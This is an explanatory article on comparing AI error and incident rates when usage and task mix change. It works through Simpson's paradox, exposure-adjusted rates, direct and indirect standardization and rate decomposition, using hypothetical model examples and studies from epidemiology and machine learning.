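# Measuring AI error rates fairly when task mix and usage change

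## Counts, rates and the mix of tasks behind them

The error rate of an AI model is the number of errors it makes divided by the number of uses in which it could have made one. Developers and their critics compare error rates to judge whether a new model is more reliable than the last, and they compare counts of harmful incidents to judge whether AI as a whole is becoming more dangerous. Both comparisons are difficult because usage changes along with the models. People give harder tasks to a model they think is better, and more people use it. A new model can therefore err less often than its predecessor on both easy and hard tasks and still have a higher overall error rate, because hard tasks make up more of its work.

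Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox. Bonovas and Piovani (2023), in *Simpson's Paradox in Clinical Research*, describe it as an association that changes, disappears or reverses when one looks within subpopulations. They trace the observation to Pearson in 1899 and Yule in 1903, before Simpson's 1951 paper. *Simpson's paradox in psychological science* gives stylized figures for a standard example, graduate admissions at Berkeley. One faculty admits 97 percent of the women who apply and 91 percent of the men. The other admits 33 percent of the women and 20 percent of the men. Yet across the two faculties together, 78 percent of the women get in, against 84 percent of the men, because 300 of the 1,000 women applied to the more selective faculty and only 100 of the 1,000 men did. In the same way, a newer AI model can have a lower error rate than an older one on both easy and hard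 tasks, yet a higher error rate overall, because more of its tasks are hard.

### Failures, rates and strata

A failure is any output or action that falls short of what the task required, such as a wrong answer, code that does not run, or advice that endangers someone. A hallucination is a kind of failure in which a model presents a statement as fact although it is false or unsupported by the model's source material. Researchers differ on which failures count as hallucinations. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), a mathematical paper, uses a "generation error rate", roughly the probability that a model's output is an error. This rate depends on which prompts the model receives.

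A count is the number of events. The usual definitions of proportion and rate come from epidemiology. The CDC, the US public-health agency, defines a proportion in its epidemiology textbook as a comparison of a part to the whole, so everything in the numerator is also in the denominator. A rate is the frequency of an event in a defined population over a specified period. Some epidemiologists use "rate" only for quantities per unit of time, while others also use it for proportions. Writers on AI mostly use it for proportions too, so a "hallucination rate" of 10 percent is usually a proportion, such as one answer in ten. This looser usage does little harm as long as the author states the denominator.

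What belongs in the denominator is exposure, which Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, define as "the opportunity for harm to occur". For a chatbot the unit might be a claim, a conversation or a user; for a self-driving car it is normally a mile. Dividing all errors by all uses, without asking what the uses were, gives the crude rate. A stratum is one group of similar tasks, such as hard factual questions, within which one can compare error rates, and the task mix is the set of shares that the strata hold in the total. With two strata the three ideas fit together like this:

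crude rate = (share of easy tasks × error rate on easy tasks) + (share of hard tasks × error rate on hard tasks)

The crude rate is a weighted average of the error rates in each stratum, however many strata there are. It changes when either the error rates or the weights change. Two models with different task mixes have crude rates with different weights, which makes Simpson's paradox possible.

### Why the mix differs

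Whether an analyst should adjust for task mix depends on why the mix differs. If a company sends its difficult legal questions to a new model and its routine ones to the old, difficulty is a confounder, because it affects both which model does the work and how likely an error is. Comparing the crude rates would then attribute the effect of the company's routing to the model. If users instead notice the new model's skill and bring it problems they would never have tried before, difficulty is a mediator, because the model affects the difficulty of the tasks, which in turn affects the errors.

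This distinction determines whether to trust the overall figure or the figures within each group. *Causal Confirmation Measures* gives two medical examples. In the first, the size of a kidney stone influences both the treatment a patient receives and the outcome, so treatments should be compared among patients with similar stones. In the second, the treatment changes the patient's blood pressure, which in turn affects the outcome. The overall figure is right in this case, because splitting patients by blood pressure would remove part of the treatment's effect.

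One cannot tell from the figures alone whether to use the split table or the total. Keiding and Clayton (2014), in *Standardization and Control for Confounding in Observational Studies*, recall that Simpson's own paper showed this by labelling the same table in two ways. In the first version, the table relates a medical treatment to an outcome, with patients split by sex. The treatment has an effect within each sex that vanishes in the total, and the split table is correct. In the second, the table describes a pack of playing cards after a baby has played with it and left the red cards and the court cards dirtier than the rest. Splitting the pack into clean and dirty cards produces an association between colour and court cards that is absent from the whole pack, so the total is correct. Keiding and Clayton conclude that one may adjust for causes but not for effects.

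The traditional definition of a confounder is a variable that exists before the treatment and is associated with both the treatment and the outcome. VanderWeele and Shpitser (2013), in *On the definition of a confounder*, point out that adjusting for some variables that fit this definition introduces bias. They propose that a variable is a confounder only if it belongs to some smallest sufficient set, meaning a set of prior variables that removes the bias when the analyst adjusts for all of them but not when any one is left out. (They use "exposure" to mean the treatment, as epidemiologists often do, not the amount of opportunity for harm.) Their definition keeps the timing requirement, which matters most for AI because a log of what people asked after six months with a model may reflect the model's effects, whereas a list of tasks that existed before anyone chose a model can supply confounders.

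### Events per unit of exposure

Differences in the amount of use are easier to handle than differences in the kind of use, and drug trials have an established method for it. Trials ordinarily report a side effect as the number of patients who had it divided by the number who took the drug. *Important Considerations for Signal Detection and Evaluation* warns that this misleads when one group stays on treatment longer, because more time under observation gives more chances to record an event, whether or not the drug caused it. Dividing the number of events by the total time at risk, in patient-months or patient-years, adjusts for this and gives the exposure-adjusted incidence rate.

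A CDC teaching example shows how the choice of denominator changes a rate. Investigators follow 2,100 women for four years and find 16 new cases of heart disease, but 1,384 of the women drop out along the way. Sixteen out of 2,100 is 7.6 per 1,000 over four years, or 1.9 per 1,000 per year. That calculation assumes that every woman who dropped out remained healthy for the full four years. The investigators actually observed the women for a total of 6,400 person-years, and 16 divided by 6,400 is 2.5 per 1,000 per year.

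The same division works for a chatbot, with conversations in place of years. Suppose a service records 50 harmful replies in 10 million conversations one year and 90 in 30 million the next. The count has risen by 80 percent, but the rate has fallen from 5 per million conversations to 3 per million. At the old rate, the growth in conversations alone would have raised the count to 150.

Chance could account for some of the fall. The usual check treats the events as a Poisson process, in which they occur independently of one another at a constant average rate. Bender and Beckmann (2019), in *Limitations of the incidence density ratio as approximation of the hazard ratio*, give the standard error of the logarithm of a rate ratio, which depends only on the two event counts. With e₁ events in the later period and e₀ in the earlier one:

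rate ratio = (90 / 30 million) ÷ (50 / 10 million) = 0.60

standard error of log(rate ratio) = √(1/e₁ + 1/e₀) = √(1/90 + 1/50) ≈ 0.176

95 percent interval = 0.60 × exp(±1.96 × 0.176) ≈ 0.42 to 0.85

The whole interval lies below 1, so a real fall in the rate is a better explanation than chance. The interval's width depends on the number of harmful replies, not the millions of conversations. If the service had recorded 10 and then 18 harmful replies in the same numbers of conversations, the ratio would still be 0.60, but the interval would run from about 0.28 to 1.30, too wide to show whether the rate had changed. Harmful replies also tend to come in clusters, for instance when a trick for getting round a safeguard spreads among users, and the true uncertainty is then larger than the formula gives.

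The rise in the count is as real as the fall in the rate. The same calculation applied to the counts alone gives a ratio of 1.8, with an interval of about 1.27 to 2.54. Anyone planning for the number of people harmed needs the count, while the rate shows whether a conversation has become safer.

### Constant risk

Dividing by exposure assumes that every unit of it carries the same risk. As the CDC puts it, ten people followed for one year must equal one person followed for ten, which is often false for diseases that become more common with age. For chatbots, the assumption is that conversations are interchangeable. Suppose that the 10 million conversations in the example averaged six messages each and the 30 million averaged three. Messages would then have increased from 60 million in the first year to 90 million in the second, and the rate per million messages would have risen from 0.83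 to 1.0. The service would have become safer per conversation but slightly worse per message, and choosing between the two measures requires some idea of how the harm comes about.

Bender and Beckmann describe a drug trial in which the assumption of constant risk over time failed badly. Of 871 men who took the prostate-cancer drug enzalutamide, 20.0 percent had at least one hot flash, against 7.9 percent of 844 men on placebo. But the median follow-up was 17.1 months in the drug group and only 5.4 months in the placebo group, so the manufacturer also reported events per 100 patient-years. These rates were 14.7 and 12.4, a ratio of 1.19 with an interval of 0.87 to 1.63. This ratio made the side effect seem to almost disappear, because the risk of a first hot flash was highest early on and the drug group's longer follow-up added many months with few events to its denominator. A survival analysis,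 which compares the groups at equal times since the start of treatment, put the ratio at 2.29, with an interval of 1.73 to 3.05. Based on simulations, Bender and Beckmann advise, as a rule of thumb, against using the simple ratio at all if one group's average follow-up is less than half the other's.

It is less clear how often this matters in practice. *Survival analysis for AdVerse events with VarYing follow-up times (SAVVY)* (Rufibach, Beyersmann and colleagues, 2024) summarizes a re-analysis of 17 randomized trials and 186 types of side effect. Assuming constant risk distorted the estimates little on its own. Ignoring competing events, such as a death that makes any later side effect impossible, distorted them far more, and combined with the constant-risk assumption it doubled the estimated probability of a side effect on average. The uncorrected proportion of patients affected was usually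 close to the best available estimate, though in the worst case it was too low by a factor of three. So the simple rate is often good enough, and the main concern is comparisons between groups with very different patterns of exposure. Comparisons of successive AI models may well fall into this category, because users stay longer and do different things.

### From harms to recorded incidents

The chatbot example took for granted that the service notices every harmful reply. Public records of AI incidents come nowhere near that. Mengesha and colleagues list three things that a raw count of incidents mixes together: how much people use the systems, how often a use does harm, and how likely anyone is to observe and report the harm. Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, name the same three and conclude that incident databases cannot measure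 risk without further data on use and on reporting. As an identity:

recorded incidents = exposure × harm per exposure × share reported

The last factor reflects reporting propensity, the chance that a harmful event, once it has happened, is noticed and recorded. Since the factors multiply, a change in one can hide or imitate a change in another. The 50 and 90 events from before are compatible with quite different histories once the share reported is unknown:

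| | Conversations | Harms per million | Share reported | Recorded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 10 million | 10 | 50% | 50 |
| Second year, reporting unchanged | 30 million | 6 | 50% | 90 |
| Second year, reporting improved | 30 million | 4 | 75% | 90 |
| Second year, reporting worsened | 30 million | 15 | 20% | 90 |

In the last row, each conversation has become 50% more dangerous, yet the recorded rate falls from 5 per million to 3. If reporting is incomplete but steady, however, the missing share cancels out of the ratio, which is why Mengesha and colleagues trust trends more than absolute numbers. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a report on AI insurance, finds that use is rising substantially faster than incidents, though the index it uses combines actual harms, thwarted harms and allegations in lawsuits. The identity implies that either safer systems or less complete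 reporting would produce this pattern.

Harm per exposure, the middle factor, is a crude rate that averages over every kind of use. Dividing by exposure doesn't correct for changes in the mix of uses, so the rate shifts when the mix does, even if no kind of use has become more or less dangerous.

### Deaths, districts and the origin of standardization

Students of mortality met this problem first, because populations differ in age and the old die more often than the young. In December 1843 Edwin Chadwick, the English sanitary reformer, told the Statistical Society of London that crude death rates were a poor guide to the length of life in different districts and classes, and proposed using the average age at death instead. At the society's next meeting, on 15 January 1844, the actuary F. G. P. Neison replied that the average age at death was no better, since no two districts had the same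 distribution of ages. Neison proposed two remedies. The first, now called direct standardization, was to work out what each district's figure would have been if its population had had the same ages as London's. The second, now called indirect standardization, was to apply one set of death rates to the different populations. Keiding and Clayton, who describe this exchange, suppose that Neison developed both methods over Christmas. They found forerunners of the second method among eighteenth-century actuaries, but no sign that Neison knew of them.

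In 1851 Neison reported 357 deaths among people of "intemperate habits" over 6,111.5 years of life. The general population's death rates would have produced 110, so the ratio of observed to expected deaths was about 3.25. In the 1850s William Farr calculated expected deaths for England's official statistics, using the country's healthiest districts as the reference. In 1883 William Ogle made direct standardization a routine part of the Registrar-General's reports, using the 1881 census as the common population.

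In 1882 the Danish economist Harald Westergaard showed that where people live, as well as their age, can distort a comparison of death rates. He studied the 341 deaths among Danish doctors between 1815 and 1870. Applying the whole country's age-specific death rates to the doctors gave an expected number of 301, which made medicine look like an unhealthy profession. But the doctors spent four-fifths of their combined years of life in Copenhagen and the provincial towns, where people died younger. When Westergaard used separate rates for the capital, the towns and the countryside, the expected number rose to 392 and the doctors appeared rather healthy. He advised dividing the material until further division no longer changed the result. The separate rates also revealed an excess of deaths among rural doctors that neither total shows, with 74 deaths where local rates predicted 53.

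## Two model generations compared step by step

Suppose a company has logs of 10,000 prompts that went to an old AI model and 10,000 that went to its successor. Reviewers have marked each answer right or wrong and sorted the prompts into three strata by difficulty. The company's routing rules sent the harder prompts to the new model, so difficulty confounds the comparison.

| Stratum | Old: prompts | Old: errors | Old: error rate | New: prompts | New: errors | New: error rate |
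|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 8,000 | 160 | 2% | 4,000 | 40 | 1% |
| Medium | 1,500 | 150 | 10% | 3,000 | 180 | 6% |
| Hard | 500 | 200 | 40% | 3,000 | 750 | 25% |
| All | 10,000 | 510 | 5.1% | 10,000 | 970 | 9.7% |

The new model has a lower error rate than the old model in every stratum, but its crude rate is almost twice as high. Hard prompts made up 5 percent of the old model's work and 30 percent of the new model's, and they accounted for 750 of the new model's 970 errors.

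### Direct standardization

Direct standardization applies both models' stratum rates to one standard mix. If sᵢ is the share of stratum i in the standard mix and pᵢ is a model's error rate in that stratum, then

standardized rate = Σ sᵢ × pᵢ

With the old model's mix as the standard, the new model's rate is

0.80 × 1% + 0.15 × 6% + 0.05 × 25% = 0.80% + 0.90% + 1.25% = 2.95%

The old model's error rate on its own task mix is its crude rate, 5.1 percent. The new model would have made about 295 errors on the same tasks, compared with the old model's 510.

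The three stratum rates are separate estimates, so their variances add, each multiplied by the square of its weight. With nᵢ for the number of prompts the model answered in stratum i:

variance = Σ sᵢ² × pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) / nᵢ

The factor pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) is the binomial variance, which StatsDirect's *Direct Standardization*, a page of statistical software documentation, prescribes for large rates. For the new model, the three terms are 1.58, 0.42 and 0.16 millionths, which sum to 2.16 millionths. The square root of that sum is the standard error, 0.147 percentage points. The 95 percent interval is 2.95 ± 1.96 × 0.147, or about 2.66 to 3.24 percent. The same formula gives an interval of 4.70 to 5.50 percent for the old model. The difference between the models is 2.15 points, with an interval of 1.66 to 2.64.

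The new model's mix can serve as the standard instead. Its own rate is then its crude 9.7 percent, and the old model's becomes

0.40 × 2% + 0.30 × 10% + 0.30 × 40% = 0.8% + 3.0% + 12.0% = 15.8%

This figure is much less certain, with an interval of 14.4 to 17.2 percent. The old model answered only 500 hard prompts, which now account for 30 percent of the weight and 88 percent of the variance.

The gap between the models is 2.15 points on one task mix and 6.1 on the other, and both figures are correct. Keiding and Clayton explain how the two relate to causal effects. If cases within a stratum carry the same risk whichever group they ended up in, 2.95 percent estimates the error rate the old model's users would have had with the new model, and 15.8 percent estimates the rate the new model's users would have had with the old one. A company deciding whether to move the remaining easy work to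 the new model needs the first estimate, and one judging whether the upgrade was worthwhile for the hard work needs the second.

### Indirect standardization

Indirect standardization starts from the prompts the new model received and works out how many errors the old model would have made on them:

expected errors = 4,000 × 2% + 3,000 × 10% + 3,000 × 40% = 80 + 300 + 1,200 = 1,580

observed-to-expected ratio = 970 / 1,580 ≈ 0.61

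The new model made 39 percent fewer errors than the old model's record predicts for the same work. In 1934 Udny Yule published an approximate standard error for this ratio, √O/E, where O is the observed number and E the expected one. (Keiding and Clayton note that Westergaard had derived it in 1882, but few people seem to have known.) Here the standard error is √970 / 1,580 ≈ 0.020, which gives an interval of 0.58 to 0.65 for the ratio.

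That interval is too narrow because the formula treats the expected number as exact. This assumption did no harm for Yule and Westergaard, who usually took their reference rates from whole national populations, but the old model's 40 percent comes from 500 prompts. Including the uncertainty in the old model's rates widens the interval to about 0.55 to 0.68.

The indirect method is a special case of the direct one. Divide the observed and the expected errors by the 10,000 prompts, and the ratio becomes 9.7 percent over 15.8 percent. Those are the two rates that direct standardization produced with the new model's mix as the standard. In symbols, with aᵢ for the new model's shares, pᵢ for its error rates and qᵢ for the old model's error rates:

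observed / expected = Σ aᵢpᵢ / Σ aᵢqᵢ

An observed-to-expected ratio therefore always has a standard mix, namely the mix of whichever model the analyst is assessing.

Analysts sometimes turn the ratio back into a rate by multiplying it by the reference group's crude rate. Here that gives 0.614 × 5.1% ≈ 3.13%, compared with the directly standardized 2.95%. The two rates differ because the new model's improvement varies by stratum. Its error rate is 0.50 times the old model's on easy prompts, 0.60 times on medium ones and 0.625 times on hard ones. Any standardized ratio is a weighted average of these three numbers. The indirect method weights them by expected errors, so the hard stratum gets 76% of the weight (1,200 of 1,580). Standardizing to the old mix weights them by the old model's actual errors, which gives the hard stratum 39% and produces a ratio of 0.58. If the new model had cut the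 error rate by the same proportion in every stratum, any weights would have given the same ratio, as Yule noted in his 1934 paper.

### Splitting the rise into model and mix

The crude rate rose by 4.6 points, from 5.1 to 9.7 percent. In 1955 the American demographer Evelyn Kitagawa proposed a way of dividing such a difference into a part due to the rates and a part due to the composition of the groups. The method treats the two groups symmetrically by using the average of their shares and the average of their rates:

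model component = Σ (new error rate − old error rate) × average share

mix component = Σ (new share − old share) × average error rate

| Stratum | Model component (points) | Mix component (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | −1 × 0.600 = −0.60 | −0.40 × 1.5 = −0.60 |
| Medium | −4 × 0.225 = −0.90 | +0.15 × 8.0 = +1.20 |
| Hard | −15 × 0.175 = −2.63 | +0.25 × 32.5 = +8.13 |
| Total | −4.1 | +8.7 |

The better model lowered the crude error rate by 4.1 points, and the shift to harder work raised it by 8.7. In the mix column, only the total has a clear meaning. For instance, the easy row shows a fall of 0.60 points because fewer easy prompts produce fewer easy errors, but replacing easy prompts with harder ones raised the crude rate.

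The epidemiologist Olli Miettinen published a multiplicative version in 1972. The ratio of the crude rates, 9.7 / 5.1 ≈ 1.90, is the product of the observed-to-expected ratio, 0.61, and a factor for the mix, 15.8 / 5.1 ≈ 3.10. The new workload would have tripled the old model's error rate, and the new model made 39 percent fewer errors than the old model would have made on that workload.

Each of Kitagawa's components is the average of two estimates, and reporting only the average hides how far apart they are. The model accounts for −2.15 points and the mix for +6.75 with the old mix as the standard, compared with −6.10 and +10.70 with the new mix. In the Oaxaca–Blinder decomposition, a related regression-based method used by economists, the two estimates can even have opposite signs. Quintero, Shreekumar and colleagues (2026), in *Do covariates explain why these groups differ?*, compared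 deaths among men and women in intensive care, using 139 subsets of one hospital dataset. With ordinary linear regression, swapping the reference group changed the sign of at least one component in 27 subsets, though only 2 of those reversals were significant at the 5 percent level. With TabPFN, a pretrained transformer for tabular data, the sign changed in 76 subsets, and 19 of the reversals were significant. In one subset, made up of patients with a moderately raised heart rate, differences in condition at admission appeared to raise men's mortality by 2.1 points when measured against women, but to lower it by 0.7 points when measured against men, though the latter figure was not distinguishable from zero.

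Quintero and colleagues recommend always reporting both directions, and they object to averaging because it hides such disagreements. In the two-model example, neither component can change sign between the two directions. The model component could do so only if each model were better in some stratum, and the mix component only if the order of task difficulty differed between the models. A table of stratum rates shows whether either condition holds.

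A decomposition also differs from a regression that predicts individual errors. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Standardization and Decomposition of Rates* gives the example of poverty and race. Race may strongly predict whether a person is poor but explain almost none of the change in the poverty rate between two years if the population's racial composition barely changed. Likewise, no matter how strongly task difficulty predicts errors, it contributes to a change in the crude error rate only if the share of hard tasks changes.

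### Why two observed-to-expected ratios do not compare

Each observed-to-expected ratio uses the assessed model's own task mix as its standard, so the ratios for two models generally have different standards. For example, suppose two equally skilled models each get 1 percent of easy tasks and 40 percent of hard tasks wrong, while the reference model gets 2 percent of easy tasks and 40 percent of hard tasks wrong. One of the two equally skilled models receives 90 percent easy tasks, and the other receives 10 percent.

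mostly easy work: (0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 40%) / (0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 40%) = 4.9% / 5.8% ≈ 0.84

mostly hard work: (0.1 × 1% + 0.9 × 40%) / (0.1 × 2% + 0.9 × 40%) = 36.1% / 36.2% ≈ 1.00

One model seems to make 16 percent fewer errors than the reference (a ratio of 0.84), and the other seems to equal it (a ratio of 1.00). Each ratio is a fair comparison with the reference on that model's own tasks, but comparing the two ratios doesn't show that the first model is better. Direct standardization avoids this mistake because two models with the same error rate in each stratum get the same result on any common task mix (20.5 percent each if half the tasks are hard).

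Yule thought this fault so serious that in 1934 he called the indirect method "hardly a method of standardisation at all". Hospitals have still relied on it for decades. *Hospital Standardized Mortality Ratio* describes one such indicator, introduced in 1999 and now used in the United Kingdom, the United States, Canada and the Netherlands. Health authorities and the media use it to rank hospitals. Statisticians have long known that such ratios cannot always be compared. *Direct risk standardisation* attributes the problem to the weights, which come from each hospital's own patients, and proposes a method that adjusts complex models of patient risk to a common population instead. *Can we trust the standardized mortality ratio?* demonstrates the defects with hypothetical hospitals but does not establish how large they are in practice, which depends on how similar the hospitals are in their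 patients and death rates.

The same paper cites earlier findings that a hospital's ratio sometimes changed over time mainly because the expected deaths changed, not the actual death rate. A developer who compares one model with a fixed reference every month could see the same effect. If the work given to the model in the example shifted gradually from mostly easy to mostly hard, its ratio would rise from 0.84 to 1.00 without any change in the model.

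### Choosing the standard mix

Direct standardization makes models comparable, but their ranking can depend on the task mix chosen as the standard. Suppose model A errs on 1 percent of easy tasks and 30 percent of hard ones, while model B errs on 3 percent and 20 percent.

| Standard mix | Model A | Model B | Fewer errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% easy, 10% hard | 3.9% | 4.7% | A |
| 50% easy, 50% hard | 15.5% | 11.5% | B |

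The two models tie when five-sixths of the tasks are easy. A does better when the share is higher, and B does better when it is lower. Neither ranking is more correct in general, because the better model for a given user depends on what share of their tasks is easy.

Statisticians have argued about this for well over a century. In the 1890s the International Statistical Institute spent several biennial meetings on the best age distribution for an international standard. In 1915 Karl Pearson and J. F. Tocher pointed out that different standard populations lead to different answers and that someone will usually object to any of them. They tried to avoid this problem by calculating from the data the weights that made the difference between two populations as statistically significant as possible. Some of these weights could be negative, which they called "irrational". For models A and B, the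 procedure would give one kind of task a positive weight and the other a negative weight, so that both differences counted in the same direction. This would be a powerful test of whether the models differ at all, but it wouldn't help anyone decide which to use.

It is more practical to take the standard mix from the decision at hand, such as the tasks a company expects next year, and to fix it before looking at the stratum rates, because an analyst who picks the mix afterwards can make either model come out ahead. Publishing the stratum rates also helps, since readers can then apply their own mix. StatsDirect's *Indirect Standardization and SMR* warns that standardization can mask differences and recommends also comparing the individual strata, and Kitagawa wrote in 1964 that no single summary could replace a detailed comparison of the rates.

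When one model is better in every stratum, as in the main example, no choice of task mix can reverse the ranking. The mix does affect the size of the gap, which ranges from 1 point if all the work is easy to 15 points if it is all hard.

### Strata that are too thin

A directly standardized rate is unreliable if any stratum with a substantial weight is poorly measured. SAS's *The STDRATE Procedure*, another software manual, recommends the direct method when the study population is large enough to give stable stratum rates. A hypothetical third model, released last week, has answered only 1,000 prompts. It made 9 errors on 900 easy prompts, 5 on 90 medium ones and 2 on 10 hard ones. Standardized to the new model's mix of 40 percent easy, 30 percent medium and 30 percent hard prompts, its error rate is 8.1 percent. One more error on a hard prompt would have raised that rate to 11.1 percent.

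The indirect method is more stable. At the old model's rates, those 1,000 prompts would produce 18 + 9 + 4 = 31 errors. The new model made 16, for a ratio of 0.52, and one more error would raise it only to 0.55. The interval is still wide, about 0.26 to 0.77, but it lies entirely below 1. The trade-off is that hard prompts account for only 4 of the 31 expected errors, so the ratio is mostly evidence about easy and medium work and is little help in deciding whether to give the third model hard tasks.

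Another advantage of indirect standardization is that it needs only the total number of errors in the group under study, not their distribution across strata. Keiding and Clayton give an example from 1905, when British statisticians wanted to study the falling birth rate but English records did not include the mothers' ages. They applied Sweden's age-specific birth rates for 1891 to the English population and compared the actual number of births with the expected number. An AI company could do something similar if it had a reliable count of failures, not labelled by difficulty, and a sample of its prompts that was.

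When a stratum has only a few hard prompts, running a model on them repeatedly gives a precise error rate for those prompts, but they may still be a poor sample of hard work in general. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) separates these two sources of uncertainty, repeated attempts and the choice of tasks, for AI agents. It notes that extra attempts cannot correct an unrepresentative task mix.

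### Strata that are too coarse

Broader strata are less likely to be thin, but they can hide differences in difficulty. The new model's apparent advantage on hard prompts, a 25 percent error rate against the old model's 40 percent, could come entirely from a difference in task mix within that stratum. Suppose the two models are equally good at hard tasks, and both fail on 20 percent of a milder kind and 60 percent of a severe kind. If half of the old model's 500 hard prompts were severe, its error rate would be 40 percent. If only one in eight of the new model's 3,000 were severe, its error rate would be 0.875 × 20% + 0.125 × 60% = 25%.

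The published comparison can also understate the improvement, and this is probably the more common error where newer models get harder work. Suppose the new model fails on 10 percent of mild and 30 percent of severe tasks, and three-quarters of its hard prompts were severe. Its failure rate in the stratum is again 25 percent, but it would have been 20 percent on the old model's half-and-half mixture.

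Westergaard's advice to keep dividing until the result stops changing applies here, although each division leaves less data in each stratum. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (2025) describes a more selective method. It first splits a change in performance, as usual, into a part due to the inputs and a part due to outcomes given those inputs. It then searches for subgroups in which performance has dropped sharply even though the average looks unremarkable. An expert decides in advance the smallest subgroup and the smallest drop worth reporting, so that the search doesn't return many tiny groups. Another option is regression on a continuous measure of difficulty, which avoids the need to choose boundaries between strata. None of these methods can adjust for differences that nobody recorded, such as which kinds of user chose which model.

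### Tasks that only one model has attempted

Both forms of standardization need overlap between the kinds of tasks the two models were given. To estimate how the old model would have done on the new model's mix, an analyst needs an old error rate for every kind of task in that mix. Suppose 1,000 of the new model's 3,000 hard prompts were overnight programming projects that nobody gave to the old model, and 450 of them failed. The old model has no error rate for these projects, and using its 40 percent error rate from other hard prompts would be a guess.

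The two models can still be compared on the remaining 9,000 prompts. The new model made 40 + 180 + 300 = 520 errors on them. At the old model's rates, there would have been 80 + 300 + 800 = 1,180, so the ratio is 0.44. This is better than the original 0.61, but it leaves out 450 of the new model's 970 errors. An honest report would give the ratio for the shared tasks and the 45 percent failure rate on the projects, and note that the old model has no comparable figure for the projects.

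*Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (2023) builds the same restriction into a general method. Its motivating example is a predictive model trained on data from West Virginia and then used in Maryland. The method compares the two states' error rates over a shared distribution of inputs that occur in both, to measure how much of the loss in accuracy comes from a changed relationship between inputs and outcomes. It attributes the rest of the loss to the change in inputs.

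The two models need to have task types in common only where the standard mix gives those types weight. If the old model's mix is the standard, the overnight projects have a weight of zero and the new model's rate is easy to calculate. But the result then covers only the kinds of work people used to ask for, which become a smaller share of the total as models take on new kinds.

### Reweighting in recent machine-learning research

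A few machine-learning researchers have started applying these methods to their own results, in one case using the epidemiologists' name for them. In *Beyond Linear Decodability*, Ji, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained robot-control models with extra labels that marked the object or destination an instruction referred to. They then tested whether the models also followed instructions from starting positions without these labels. On LangGap, a set of simulated household tasks, a model called LingBot-VA succeeded in 14.8 percent of attempts from labelled positions and 24.8 percent from unlabelled ones. Taken alone, these figures suggest that the labels lowered the success rate from the positions that had them.

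The explanation was the task mix. In some tasks the instruction changed which object the robot had to pick up, and in others it changed where the object had to go. The second kind, which Ji and colleagues call Place tasks, made up 40.7 percent of the labelled attempts but only 5.9 percent of the unlabelled ones, because of the way the labels had been collected. LingBot-VA failed every Place attempt in both groups. On Pick tasks it did about equally well in the two, at 25.0 and 26.3 percent. Ji and colleagues identify this as a case of Simpson's paradox and correct it by direct standardization:

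standardized success rate = (1 − π\*) × Pick success rate + π\* × Place success rate

Here π\* is the share of Place tasks in the benchmark, excluding task types that had no labels. It is 23.1 percent (12 of 52 tasks) for LangGap and 6.1 percent (3 of 49) for a second benchmark, LIBERO-CF. With the LangGap share, LingBot-VA's rates become 19.2 and 20.3 percent, and the ten-point gap shrinks to about one point. For another model, InternW0-Δ, the rates change from 69.1 and 76.1 percent to 73.0 and 73.9 percent, so the gap also narrows.

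This is a sensible standard because it doesn't depend on how many starting positions received labels. But the results for a third model, OpenWAM, show how much the choice of standard can affect the comparison. Its pooled rates were almost equal, at 65.4 percent from labelled positions and 64.7 percent from unlabelled ones, while its standardized rates were 64.2 and 59.4 percent. OpenWAM did slightly worse from labelled positions on Pick tasks (62.5 against 66.5 percent) and much better on Place tasks (69.7 against 35.7 percent). If the standard used LIBERO-CF's Place share of 6.1 percent instead of 23.1 percent, the order would reverse, with rates of about 62.9 percent from labelled positions and 64.6 percent from unlabelled ones.

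The 35.7 percent also comes from only 14 attempts. Ji and colleagues calculated intervals with a bootstrap, which repeatedly redraws the sample at random to see how much the result varies. They redrew whole tasks first and then attempts within each task, because attempts at the same task tend to succeed or fail together. OpenWAM's intervals for the two groups, 51.5 to 75.4 percent and 47.8 to 71.9 percent, overlap too much to show which group did better. In LIBERO-CF, the Place stratum for entirely new scenes has only one task, on which InternW0-Δ succeeded every time and LingBot-VA never did. The stratum's low weight of 6.1 percent keeps that task from distorting the total.

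Reweighting can also show how a model would do in a setting where nobody has tested it. In *Answer or Defer?*, Sabbaghziarani, Ghazvinian and colleagues (2026) had eight AI models judge whether brain scans showed a tumour or other gross abnormality. One of them, Gemma-4-12B, correctly flagged 61.6 percent of the abnormal images and correctly cleared 70.2 percent of the normal ones. About 70 percent of the images in the patient dataset were abnormal, so per 1,000 images the model would flag 431 abnormal ones and 89 normal ones, and 17 percent of its flags would be wrong. If only 10 percent of images were abnormal, at the same rates it would flag 62 abnormal ones and 268 normal ones, and 81 percent of its flags would be wrong. This assumes that the model's accuracy on each type of image stays the same as the mix changes, which may not hold when the patients or scanners differ too.

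Reitich (2026), in *Correction and Corruption*, tested how well such predictions work. The paper is about systems that add a further model call to an existing answer, for example by showing a model another model's worked solution and having it solve the problem again. The extra call corrects some wrong answers and spoils some right ones. If p₀ is the accuracy beforehand, c the share of wrong answers corrected and γ the share of right answers spoiled, then

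change in accuracy = (1 − p₀) × c − p₀ × γ

This is a weighted average over two strata, the answers that were initially wrong and those that were right. The same c and γ can therefore raise a weak model's accuracy and lower a strong one's. For the extra call to raise accuracy, the correction rate must be more than 3 times the spoiling rate when initial accuracy is 75 percent, and more than 19 times when it is 95 percent.

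Reitich used arithmetic problems at five levels of structural depth, the number of nested layers of operations. Mistral solved each problem alone and then again after seeing a solution by Llama 3.2. On one set of 500 problems, seeing Llama's solutions raised Mistral's accuracy from 34.6 to 85.2 percent. Reitich estimated the rates c and γ from two sets of problems and used them to predict Mistral's final accuracy on a third. One version used a single pair of rates for all problems, and another used a separate pair for each depth. Reitich made predictions first for an equal mix of depths and then for mixes of a single depth, changing only the weights given to the depths and making no new model calls.

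| Mix of problems | Average prediction error, one pair of rates | Average prediction error, rates by depth |
|---|---|---|
| Equal mix of five depths | 0.78 points | 0.84 points |
| One depth only, average | 7.1 points | 3.8 points |
| One depth only, worst case | 14.1 points | 9.9 points |

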